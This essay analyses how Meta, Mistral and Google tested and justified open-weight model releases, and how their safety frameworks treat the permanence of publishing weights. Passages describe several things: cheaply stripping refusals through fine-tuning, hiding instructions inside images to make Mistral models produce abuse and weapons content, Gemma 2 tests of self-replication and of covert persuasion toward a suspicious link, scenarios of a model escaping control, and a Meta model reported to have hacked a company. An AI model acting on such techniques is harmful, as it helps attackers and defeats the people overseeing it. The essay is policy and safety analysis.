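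Participants in the hacking study used an "unmoderated" 405B. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) complained that Meta seemed to have tested only the version with its safety training intact, which would have been a closed-source safety test of an open model. The complaint was reasonable, since Meta's main technical paper does not mention the unmoderated version in its account of the study, but it was wrong about the hacking study. Meta had recognised that an attacker would not be dealing with a model that refuses, and in this respect it tested for open release in a way it had not described doing for Llama 2.

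Wan and colleagues also tested the model with less human help. In a simulated ransomware attack, the 405B made 23 attempts on a Windows server and the 70B made 20. Both found the server's open ports, but all their attempts to exploit its weaknesses failed. In a test of personalised scam messages, with an AI model playing the victim, human graders gave the 405B an average of 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model. Wan and colleagues thought the Llama models could help run moderately convincing scams on a large scale, and recommended that companies hosting them monitor their use and install Llama Guard. For scammers who run their own copies, they rely on the claim that Llama is no worse than what is already available.

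None of this testing involved malicious fine-tuning. Wan and colleagues wrote that users who fine-tuned the model, or connected it to software that helps it work as an agent, "may be more successful", and left fine-tuning to future evaluations. Google researchers had already built software around existing models that improved the models' results on part of an earlier Meta hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, without changing the weights.

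### The chemical and biological study

In the second study, on chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, covering how to acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver the agent. Some teams had no formal scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams used only the internet. The remaining teams also had Llama 3 models connected to web search, tools for running code, and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers that Meta had preloaded. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success, using a Delphi process, a structured method for bringing a panel's judgements closer together.

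*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that teams with Llama did not do significantly better than teams without it, whether they used the 70B or the 405B model. This was also true when chemical and biological scenarios were considered separately. Meta judged that there was a low risk that releasing the models would make chemical or biological attacks more likely.

This test was in one way more demanding than the hacking study, because Meta gave the model tools and reading material that a capable attacker might supply. But Meta did not publish the number of teams or their scores. It said a calculation showed that the sample was large enough for statistical analysis, but did not say how small an effect the study could have detected. Nobody had to carry out the plans in a laboratory either, where a model might help more by explaining mistakes, or less because practical skill matters more than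 instructions.

The most serious gap is that Meta did not say whether it had removed the model's refusals. If the teams used the ordinary version and it declined to answer their most dangerous questions, they would have relied on the internet and done about as well as the control teams. The study would then have found no uplift, whatever the model knew. Center for AI Policy's complaint therefore remains unanswered for biology, where it matters more. Removing the refusals would not have been difficult. When Llama 3.1 was released, Ladish wrote that Palisade could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for 50 cents. Meta described no malicious fine-tuning in this study either, so neither study combined good tools, extra training in the dangerous subject and a model without refusals.

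Thezvi's general objection was that "you must test the thing you are irreversibly causing to exist". He would give weight to the results only if the testers had used a deliberately unsafe version, and even then only partly. Yet he was at least 99% confident that Llama 3.1 was safe enough to release, because people had long used models about as capable as GPT-4 and knew roughly what they could do. NTIA, a US government agency, similarly found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave uplift for chemical or biological weapons. RAND, a research organisation, had compared 15 teams planning biological attacks with and without the models of summer 2023, and found no significant difference between their plans.

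The release of Llama 3.1 was probably safe in this respect, but Meta's study seems to have added only a little to the grounds for thinking so. That would matter little for a single release, but it matters if Meta relied on the same kind of study for a later, stronger model, because a test that cannot detect danger would produce the same reassuring result for a dangerous model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) points out that the earlier studies by RAND and others also lacked well-defined criteria. It proposes that researchers set minimum and maximum levels of education for participants, consider attacks that could cause at least 100 casualties, and specify how often users must succeed before the uplift counts. Meta sorted its participants by skill and had experts score the plans, but it did not announce beforehand how much uplift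 would have led it to withhold the weights.

### "Some qualitative change"

Zuckerberg had discussed withholding a model in his April interview with Patel, published on the 18th, the day Meta released the two smaller Llama 3 models. He said that he was strongly inclined towards open source but had not "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He added that Meta would not open-source a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

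This goes further than anything in the letter three months later. It implies that some models should never be made permanently public, and that Meta would have to identify them before release. When Patel asked what sort of change he had in mind, Zuckerberg said it was hard to answer in the abstract. He said any product can behave badly, which is acceptable "as long as you can mitigate it", so for him the question was which behaviours Meta could not mitigate.

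Patel replied that if the mitigation consists of fine-tuning, anyone with the weights can remove it. "That's true," Zuckerberg said. He expected most people to use the model as supplied but some to try, in bad faith, to strip out the protections, which he called an issue. This undermines his earlier answer, which made release depend on whether Meta could mitigate the danger, because the bad-faith users who matter most may be able to remove the mitigation after release. Zuckerberg did not revise his condition and went on to talk about the dangers of concentrated power.

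Later in the conversation, Patel said he wished Meta would write down a specific finding that would rule out open release, as other companies had begun to do. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side", but said Meta was focusing on harms such as fraud and violence, which he expected to remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. When Meta released the 405B in July, its only stated condition for withholding a model was Zuckerberg's remark about a qualitative change, which left Meta to decide when one had occurred. Meta published written thresholds the following February.

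Patel also asked Zuckerberg whether he would give away a model that had cost $10 billion if it were entirely safe. He said yes, "as long as it's helping us". Meta gained when outsiders made Llama cheaper to run, but he said the calculation would become "trickier" if the model itself became the product. Meta could therefore stop publishing its best models for commercial reasons alone, so a decision to withhold one would not by itself show that the permanence of a release had influenced Meta.

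## What Mistral and Google said when they released open weights

In September 2023 Mistral, a French start-up founded a few months earlier by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, released its first model, Mistral 7B, in a way that made it especially hard to withdraw. It announced the model on Twitter with a magnet link, a line of text that lets file-sharing software find a file on other people's computers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* explained that the model would stay available as long as one person kept sharing it. Meta's first LLaMA had leaked over the same kind of network earlier that year.

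Mistral's launch statement, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (Mistral AI, 2023), contains nothing about permanence. The company expected open models to be "precious safeguards" against misuse, because governments and companies could audit them for flaws and use them to detect misinformation. It also wrote that customers who hold the weights control the model behind their product, keep their data private and can set their own guardrails. Zuckerberg made a similar case for customer control ten months later.

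### A tool like a programming language

Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, defended the release at a conference the following week, as reported in Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He described Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", and pointed out that people use programming languages to write malware as well as ordinary software. He concluded that whoever builds an application with a model is responsible for making it safe, and that Mistral's duty was to give those developers tools for building guardrails.

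In November, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Mensch applied the same reasoning to the law in a statement that Willison (2023) reproduced. He argued that governments should regulate the uses of language models, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. He compared models to the programming language C, which governments do not regulate even though somebody might write malware in it. Instead, they ban malware and strengthen networks.

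Mensch told the conference that the best way to ensure safety was to build a model that could answer any prompt, then instruct it in what it may and may not answer. This approach makes practical sense because the maker of an application knows what people will do with it, while the maker of a general model does not. A crime novelist, a poison-control centre and a homework app for ten-year-olds need different limits, and a single set of refusals trained into the weights will be too strict for some of them or too loose for others.

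His argument also fits permanent releases better than he spelled out. Refusals built into published weights don't last, as users of Llama 2 had shown within two days, so a developer that relies on them offers protection it cannot maintain. An application maker that runs its product on its own servers can watch for abuse, add filters later or close accounts. If the developer gives up those powers on release, it makes sense for the law to put duties on the people who still have them. Nobody can withdraw the C programming language either. Copies of its compilers, which turn C code into working software, have been spreading for 50 years, and hardly anyone regards that as a safety problem.

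### Users who accept no duty

But a fraudster who downloads the weights is also the application maker. He has no customers to protect and no intention of adding guardrails, so making him responsible for safety achieves nothing.

Mensch answered that the law punishes misuse and defenders strengthen their systems. Societies deal with most tools this way, and it works reasonably well when the police can find the offender and the damage is limited, but badly when one person could do enormous damage before anyone intervened. Mensch's example of a defence was network security, so biological misuse is as much of a problem for his argument as for Zuckerberg's.

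The comparison with C is weakest when the user lacks knowledge. A compiler translates instructions a programmer has already written, so it is little use to someone who doesn't know how to write malware, but a language model can write the malware for him. Mensch partly acknowledged this when he said that models offer "a higher level of abstraction" than C, but he treated the difference as one of degree. That is about right for a weak model, but as models improve, the developer supplies a larger share of what a crime requires. The law already restricts some ordinary goods for this reason. The EU limits sales of strong hydrogen peroxide to the public because a few buyers would make explosives with it.

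The tool argument therefore depends on a factual claim about what models can do, which Mensch made when he wrote that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". The claim was defensible for the models of 2023, but someone has to check it again for each new model. Because the release is permanent, the check has to happen before publication, when only the developer and anyone it invites can run the model. Application makers cannot do it in time because they get the weights when fraudsters do.

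### The criticism of Mistral 7B

Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, compiled a list of 178 questions with Mistral 7B's answers. His list and 404 Media's tests showed that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for suicide or for killing a spouse.

Röttger objected mainly that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms". He said Mistral had either run no safety tests or decided not to publish them, and that it should have made clear from the start if it intended to share an unmoderated model. He thought this mattered more because Mistral was promoting its model as an alternative to Llama 2, in which safety was a key design principle.

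The launch statement does mention misuse and "responsible usage", so the objection is slightly too strong if taken literally. Mistral was opening a code repository and a chat channel for responsible usage. But the statement contains nothing about how Mistral 7B behaved or whether anyone had tested it for safety.

Mistral did not immediately respond to 404 Media's request for comment, but at some point after Röttger posted his findings, it added a note to the release page. The note described the chat version as a quick demonstration without "any moderation mechanism" and invited the community to help develop guardrails. Mensch said at the conference on 4 October that the missing safeguards were "not a mistake".

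That answers a charge of carelessness, but Röttger complained about disclosure, which matters on Mensch's own theory because application makers can hardly take over a duty if the developer doesn't tell them that it has left it to them. The model was not a neutral tool either. When 404 Media asked how to beat one's wife, it refused and suggested a therapist, but it explained in seven steps how to attack a woman in the street. An application maker who wanted to add guardrails to the model first had to find out which ones it already had.

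Mistral's launch also made Meta's caution over Llama 2 look less effective. In Mistral AI's list of the smallest models to have scored above 60% on the MMLU exam, the entry before Mistral 7B was the 34B version of Llama 2, which Meta had held back because it had not finished red teaming. Two months later, Mistral made similar ability, at least on this exam, permanently available in a model about a fifth of the size, without publishing any safety tests.

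### Mistral's later promises

In 2024 Mistral made promises that are hard to reconcile with Mensch's division of labour. It and 15 other organisations, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories promised to develop and deploy their most advanced models responsibly, and to show how they had done so by publishing a safety framework. Such a framework covers the developer's own conduct, regardless of what application makers do later. Meta published one in February 2025. It is not clear that Mistral ever did, and without one outsiders have nothing to check its releases against.

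Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, according to *Mistral AI*, a page in the European software directory europe-alternatives.pages.dev. The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, as reproduced by cop-reader.pages.dev, begins with a commitment to adopt a safety and security framework. But according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones on the European market, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

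Mistral lists Large 3, an open-weight model from December 2025, only as a "General Purpose AI Model" in *Mistral Large 3.0* (Mistral AI). If that classification is right, Mistral could sign the Code and publish Large 3 without having to follow the safety chapter for that model. Mistral has continued to ask for lighter rules, calling in an April 2026 policy paper for "simplifying regulation without sacrificing values".

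Mistral went furthest on child sexual abuse material, in commitments it made in 2024 with Thorn, a charity that works against child abuse. It encouraged "developer ownership in safety by design" and promised to describe the steps it had taken to prevent downstream misuse of its models. It also acknowledged that "bad actors" had built models specifically to produce such material.

Euronews (2025) reported in May on tests of two of Mistral's image-reading models, in which the testers hid instructions inside image files. The larger model, Pixtral-Large, was on average 60 times more likely to produce child sexual exploitation content than OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two Mistral models were also 18 to 40 times more likely to produce dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear information. Thorn told Euronews that it was not then working with Mistral on red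 teaming, although the two were in discussions.

These ratios need some care because the testers worked for a company that sells AI security, and 60 times a very low rate can still be low. They also tested unmodified models through hosting services, so the results are weak evidence about altered copies. The results are still relevant to application makers, who would have had to close that gap themselves if they built on Pixtral.

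Mistral has continued to promote openness mainly as a way to give customers control. In its December 2025 announcement of Mistral 3, the company wrote that the release put advanced AI "directly into your hands". In *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), it described the model as continuing its commitment to "open, accessible, and customizable AI". It released the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as it had Mistral 7B.

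In August 2026 Mistral also released Shieldstral, which is close to what Mensch had said the company owed developers. Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* (2026) describes a small open-weight model that checks text and images against a policy. An application maker writes the policy as a yes-or-no question and receives a safety score, without retraining anything. The model can therefore suit both the novelist and the homework app, but it won't stop a fraudster, who will not install it.

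Mistral AI released Large 4, its largest recent model, in two steps. On 6 October 2026 it offered a hosted preview, with a note that open weights were "coming soon". The Next Web reported the release of the weights later that month. In the weeks between, Mistral could have seen how people used the model and changed its mind about publishing the weights. However, Mistral did not give this as the purpose in its release note, and it advertised a two-week discount there, which suggests an ordinary product launch.

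### Google's "irreversible" release

Unlike Mistral, Google explicitly addressed the permanence of its release. On 21 February 2024 it released the first two Gemma models, with about 2 and 7 billion weights. In the technical report, *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues, 2024), Google wrote that "our emphasis on safety stems from the irreversible nature of this release", and it repeated the point in the conclusion. It added that the harms from open models were "not yet well defined" and that there was no established way to evaluate them.

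Google's terms of use prohibited malicious fine-tuning of Gemma, but Mesnard and colleagues wrote, "We cannot prevent bad actors from fine tuning Gemma for malicious intent." They added that Google could not put filters around Gemma as it could around a hosted model, and that protecting against deliberate misuse would require further work.

In Google's launch post, *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), Anne Bertucio and Helen King wrote that Google had held Gemma to a "higher bar" than its proprietary models when it evaluated the risk of abuse, "given the more limited mitigations currently available for open models". This reasoning is sound, because a company should demand more of a model before release if it can do less about it afterward. They listed evaluations for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and self-replication.

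However, it is hard to tell how high the bar was. The technical report's table of safety results covers toxic language, social bias and truthfulness, but not weapons or hacking. The report's account of responsible deployment doesn't describe testing a maliciously fine-tuned copy either, although Google had just admitted that it could not prevent people from making one.

Gemma was a small model, and a modified copy was unlikely to be a serious danger. Google judged that the release would have a "negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", because people already had access to more capable systems. This argument from marginal risk was the main reason for Google's decision.

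### From Gemma 2 to Gemma 4

Google's account of permanence and the testing it described changed over the next three generations.

| Release | What Google wrote about permanence | Assessment it described |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2024 | Permanence was the reason for its emphasis on safety | A "higher bar" than for proprietary models |
| Gemma 2, 2024 | An irreversible release carries "inherent risk" | Tests of hacking, self-replication, persuasion and weapons knowledge |
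| Gemma 3, 2025 | Permanence "requires rigorous risk assessment" | A "streamlined" set of evaluations |
| Gemma 4, 2026 | No mention | The "same rigorous safety evaluations" as for Gemini, its hosted models |

Google published its most detailed results in *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024). The largest model, with 27 billion weights, solved 34 of 76 simple hacking challenges, compared with 12 for an earlier Gemma coding model and 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. On two harder sets of 13 challenges, it solved one and none. It completed 22 of the 45 intermediate steps in ten self-replication tasks but failed every task, including the easiest, installing a Bitcoin wallet. When the model had a secret goal of persuading people to click a suspicious link, 34% clicked it, about the same as with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

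These tests were better suited to a permanent release than most of Meta's red teaming of Llama 2, which had mainly measured refusals. Riviere and colleagues measured what Gemma 2 could do, and removing a model's refusals will not enable it to copy itself across the internet if it cannot install a Bitcoin wallet. But they tested the model as supplied. Extra training on hacking problems might well have raised its score on the challenges, and Google didn't report trying this.

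Google also wrote that it had "yet to receive any reports of malicious use" of Gemma, and gave an email address for reporting it. This is weak reassurance, because people who misuse downloaded copies have no reason to report themselves.

Google described less testing for Gemma 3, released in March 2025. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), it explained that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model "often provides sufficient assurance for less capable ones", so it reserved in-depth tests for models that might pose a heightened risk. It checked Gemma 3 for policy violations and used a multiple-choice test to measure the model's knowledge of weapons, which it judged to be low. Google wrote that it was balancing "development speed with targeted safety testing".

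The heuristic is reasonable up to a point. Gemma 3 was clearly weaker than Google's best hosted model, scoring 42.4 on a test of graduate-level science questions where Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7. If the stronger model cannot do something dangerous, the weaker one probably can't either. But this reasoning holds only if Google found that Gemini lacked the dangerous ability. If Gemini had it and Google relied on filters and monitoring to contain it, those protections would not come with Gemma's weights. People can also fine-tune Gemma in ways that Google would not allow on its own servers, so a fair comparison would use a version of Gemini fine-tuned to cause harm.

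When it released Gemma 3, Google again expected a "negligible effect", citing "the number of larger powerful open models available". For Gemma 2, it had referred to "larger and more powerful" ones. By Google's own figures, the rivals were larger, but only one open model, DeepSeek-R1, scored higher than Gemma 3 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbot answers. The leaderboard measures people's preferences, so it doesn't refute Google's claim about risk, but it does suggest that Gemma no longer trailed far behind other open models.

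By 2026 Google had stopped mentioning that open-weight releases are permanent. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) does not mention irreversibility or discuss malicious fine-tuning. Yet the largest Gemma 4 scored 84.3 on the science test, twice the score of the largest Gemma 3. On a hard test of completing tasks on a computer, it scored 36, up from 4. Google reported fewer policy violations than with earlier models but gave no results for weapons knowledge or hacking.

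Google tested Gemma 4 without external safety filters. That was the right choice because users can run the model without them, but the tests still left its trained refusals in place. Google used the same evaluations as for Gemini, which may have been more demanding than the streamlined set for Gemma 3. However, using the same evaluations for both is not the higher bar of 2024, which Google had justified by a difference between open and hosted models that still exists. Google also released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which The Decoder noted was a first for the family. This removed the original terms against harmful use, but probably made little practical difference because Google could rarely have enforced them.

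### What each company would have to do about a bad result

Suppose a tester fine-tunes the model a month before launch and finds that it gives a novice real help with a dangerous virus. Mensch's 2023 statements would not have required Mistral to act, because he had held application makers responsible and left the remedy to governments. Still, the finding would have contradicted his claim about how models behave, and he might well have changed his mind. Mistral's promise in Seoul would require it to do more, but how much depends on a framework that may not exist.

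Google would find it harder to publish. In 2024 it wrote that it released models only when the benefits were significant and the risks of misuse were "low or can be mitigated". For Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, it had to be confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the foreseeable risks. It also claimed to have upheld its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which defines levels of capability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Given the virus finding, Google could hardly claim that the risk was low, or that it could mitigate it in copies it no longer controlled.

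However, these conditions apply only to risks Google has looked for, and none of the safety sections in its four Gemma reports describes the fine-tuning test that would reveal them. Google also decides for itself whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and it has not said what score or result would decide the question. It has kept the weights of its Gemini models private throughout, but it sells access to those models, so keeping them private doesn't show that its safety conditions have ever stopped an open release.

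## Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), dated 3 February, describes how the company would assess its most advanced models for catastrophic risk and what level of risk would stop a release. Google did not name a test result that would make it keep a model's weights private, and Meta's framework came closer to doing so. Ten months before the framework's release, Dwarkesh Patel had urged Mark Zuckerberg to put such a test result in writing.

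The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's acknowledgement that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it a "refreshing concession" after the company's long campaign for open source. It also pointed out that Meta had little choice, because it had promised at the Seoul summit to publish thresholds for intolerable risk.

### From reference class to decision

Suppose Meta is training a model whose weights it hopes to publish, and wants to know whether the model would help amateurs make a biological weapon.

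Meta first chooses a reference class, a group of existing models from Meta and other companies that it expects the new model to resemble. It compares the new model with this group throughout training and uses the group to decide which tests and safeguards the model needs. If Meta expects the model to be much more capable than any available model, it also looks for new kinds of danger in advance.

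Meta then works backwards from six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each outcome, it has written at least one threat scenario describing how someone could use a model to cause it. One outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill. In the scenario for that outcome, a small group might learn to carry out complex laboratory procedures reliably. This requires certain enabling capabilities, such as interpreting scientific images and data. Meta publishes examples of these capabilities but not the detailed steps of its scenarios, because it is still working out how to balance openness with security.

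Meta then tests an early version of the model for the enabling capabilities, in what it calls an "absence validation test". If the model performs too poorly to make the scenario possible, training can continue. Otherwise, Meta runs more demanding tests, which may include uplift studies. The testers give the model the tools and supporting software that a particular attacker might add. They may also consider the attacker's budget and ability to obtain restricted materials or a laboratory.

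Finally, Meta estimates the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. A leadership team can then ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release.

### The three thresholds

| Threshold | Meta's rule | What the model would do | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Stop development | "Uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario that could lead to catastrophe, with a risk Meta cannot mitigate in the planned form of release | A small number of experts |
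| High | Do not release | Provide "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario, without enabling anyone to carry out a scenario that could lead to catastrophe | A core research team |
| Moderate | Release | Provide no significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release strategy |

A model uniquely enables a scenario only if that scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model that made an attack cheaper or more likely would not meet this standard if the attackers could have carried out the attack without it.

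When a model reaches the critical threshold, Meta pauses development and checks whether any other barrier would prevent the scenario from leading to the catastrophe. If it finds one, it adds that barrier to the framework as a new scenario and tests the model again, which may lower the model's risk level from critical to high. If it finds none, development stays paused until Meta has adequate safeguards.

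The boundary between high and moderate matters most for an open-weight release, because Meta withholds the weights at the upper two levels. That boundary depends on what counts as "significant" uplift.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible release

Meta does write about irreversibility in the framework, but it is referring to harm. It considers only outcomes that meet four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a route to the outcome and simulate part of it.
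- Catastrophic: the damage would be devastating, large in scale and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring the outcome about in that form with existing tools and resources.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the effects immediately, or no feasible remedy can prevent them.

If an attacker used a hosted model to help start an epidemic with a new virus, the epidemic could meet all four criteria even if Meta shut the model down the next day. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the framework without the front matter and most of the footnotes. Meta does not state anywhere in that copy that releasing weights is permanent.

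Permanence can nevertheless determine whether a harm is irremediable. If fraudsters use a hosted model for scams that grow over two years, Meta can close their accounts in the third month and prevent most of the losses, but it can't do this if they have the weights. Being able to withdraw a model helps most against slow harms like this, yet an assessor who considers only the harm itself might call it remediable and exclude it. Meta did include large-scale, long-running scams among its six outcomes, so it does not seem to have applied the irremediability criterion strictly.

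The framework can account for permanence without mentioning it. Meta wrote that it would consider the planned form of release when choosing its tests, and a model is critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk in that "proposed deployment context". Filters might make a model safe enough to host but not to publish, so the same model could be critical only if Meta planned to release its weights. This is a sensible way to handle permanence, as long as the assessors count only the safeguards that will still work after people download the weights.

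### Which safeguards survive a download

Meta gave four examples of its safeguards, and they last for different lengths of time:

- Fine-tuning carries over into every copy, but users can reverse it.
- Misuse filtering and response protocols work only where whoever runs the model keeps them switched on.
- Sanctions screening and geogating, which block people by identity or location, can limit who downloads the model from Meta. They do nothing about a copy that one of those people posts elsewhere.
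- Staged release protects the public until the final stage. Some of the benefit can last, because defenders may use the time to fix their own systems. Meta described the purpose as preparing "the external ecosystem".

None of these reliably stops a determined person who has the weights from using a dangerous ability. If Meta rated a model as high risk, it would therefore have to remove the ability itself or keep the weights private. On this reading, the framework is stricter than anything Mistral or Google had published about its open models.

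However, Meta did not tell its assessors to disregard safeguards that users can remove. The framework's main text mentions that an attacker might add tools to the model, but not that an attacker might fine-tune it. Its passage on whether safeguards can withstand attacks such as adversarial prompts concerns models that Meta is not considering for external release, which outside attackers would find hardest to reach.

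### A high rating after release

Suppose Meta publishes the weights of a model it has rated moderate risk, and a year later somebody finds a way to make the model much better at planning attacks. Meta tests it again and rates it high risk. At that level, the framework requires Meta to withhold the model and limit access to a core research team, but Meta can no longer do either because the weights are already public.

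The framework has no separate rule for open-weight models found to be riskier after release. Meta wrote that it would observe models in use and revise the framework in response, and that it "may choose to reevaluate certain models" afterwards. It did not say what it would do if a reevaluation found greater risk. It also listed better ways of monitoring open models after release as a subject for future research.

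Meta could still delay a successor, warn governments and the makers of vulnerable software, or ask download sites to remove the model. A framework written for a company that publishes weights could have committed Meta to these steps and required a safety margin at the outset.

### Objections to the thresholds

The Center for AI Policy complained that the framework covered only misuse by people, although experts expected 2025 to bring many more AI agents, which act on their own for longer. Meta had said it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than on theoretical risks that its models might never pose. That was a reasonable priority for a first version, but it left out scenarios in which a model escapes human control. Publishing the weights matters in those scenarios too, because a developer cannot shut down other people's copies.

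The group also asked what "uniquely" meant, and whether Meta's model would still count if another model or a small team of experts could do the same thing. Meta's definition suggests that it would not, at least where the attackers could have used the alternative.

This leaves a gap between the upper two thresholds. Suppose two companies each have a model that could guide an attacker through a whole scenario. Neither model is critical, because neither uniquely enables the scenario, and neither is high, because that definition excludes models that enable anyone to carry out such a scenario. Meta would presumably classify its own model as high, though the control group in its uplift studies may have access to existing AI models.

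The Center for AI Policy's third objection was that a threshold applied only if a model had every enabling capability. This is slightly overstated, because a model can reach the high threshold by providing significant uplift on key tasks. But Meta's first round of tests checks whether all the capabilities are present, so a model that lacked one might never face the more demanding tests. After an open release, an attacker could add the missing capability by fine-tuning the model or using a second one.

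Meta set no numerical thresholds for uplift. It explained in a footnote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive ones, so senior staff would decide with advice from experts. An arbitrary number could give false confidence, but without one, outsiders have little to check. If a larger study confirmed the 22% improvement among novices in Meta's Llama 3.1 hacking study, nobody outside Meta could tell from the framework whether that was significant uplift.

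The framework was also somewhat unclear about which models it covered. Its introduction refers to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, whereas its glossary refers only to models that exceed them. Under the glossary's definition, Meta would not have to apply the framework before publishing a model that only matched the most advanced ones.

### The April 2026 revision

Meta replaced the document on 7 April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which addressed several of these objections. It covers loss of control, and it applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations or likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models. Meta also largely replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute", which requires only that the model be "a material factor" in the outcome, so more models should reach the upper thresholds.

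At the same time, Meta softened the rules for models that reach its risk thresholds. "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations", and "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than it sounds, since under the 2025 version staff also had to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, after which they could presumably release it. The new wording suits a hosted model, for which filters and monitoring may be enough.

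The revision is in some ways stricter about open weights. When Meta considers publishing a model, it now promises to train the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. It also promises to assess safeguards against people who can change the model's behaviour through further training. This is the first Meta document discussed here to require a test of the altered model before publishing weights. OpenAI had already run similar tests before releasing gpt-oss eight months earlier.

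Meta also set a numerical threshold for hacking ability. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates it moderate risk or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta treats it as high risk until harder tests show otherwise. For an open release, Meta also runs these tests on fine-tuned versions of the model.

The example for biology is harder to apply to published weights. A model above the moderate level should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of prompts in a biological weapons test, and at least 40% when testers use typical adversarial attacks. A hosting company could catch some of the remaining requests by monitoring accounts, but nobody monitors a downloaded copy. If Meta kept its promise about further training, even a 100% refusal rate could hardly make a high-risk model safe to publish. However,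 Meta wrote that it might demand more where the form of deployment increased the risk.

The revision does not mention that release is permanent. Meta now promises to update its published risk report promptly if a model is involved in a major incident or moves from hosted use to open release. An update would help governments and other developers respond, but it would do nothing about copies already downloaded. Meta also wrote that catastrophic harms that unfold gradually or can be partly remedied belong to its other safety processes, so the framework now excludes more of the harms that a recall could limit.

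### From Llama 4 to a hosted Muse Spark

In April 2025, two months after publishing the first framework, Meta released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of what Meta made public, reports that Meta only previewed a larger model, Behemoth. Not releasing a model is evidence that the framework worked only if Meta's reason was the level of risk.

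In February 2025, Meta wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly. In July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as Bellan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* contrasted this with his 2024 argument that open models would be safer, and suggested he was preparing for a future in which Meta's most advanced AI was less open.

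Zuckerberg gave a safety reason, but there were also commercial reasons. Fortune (2025) noted that rivals can copy an open model or build on it, which reduces its developer's advantage. This mattered less to Meta when it did not depend on selling access to models.

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026, the day after it revised the framework (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*). It kept the weights private and planned to give selected partners a preview, according to Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset*. Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported from unnamed sources that Meta planned to offer open versions eventually. Before doing so, Meta wanted to keep some parts proprietary, which is not a safety reason, and to make sure that the release would not add new levels of safety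 risk.

### The return to open weights

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Private at launch |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Undecided at launch |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 | Published |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Private |

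Meta returned to open releases on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) described this largely as a competitive and political decision. Chinese open models were approaching the capabilities of the best American models, and Meta's own recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta could use openness to stand out and to argue for government support.

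Zuckerberg also gave a safety reason for openness that day. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he called the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argued against concentrating AI in a few institutions, much as he had in 2024. The essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

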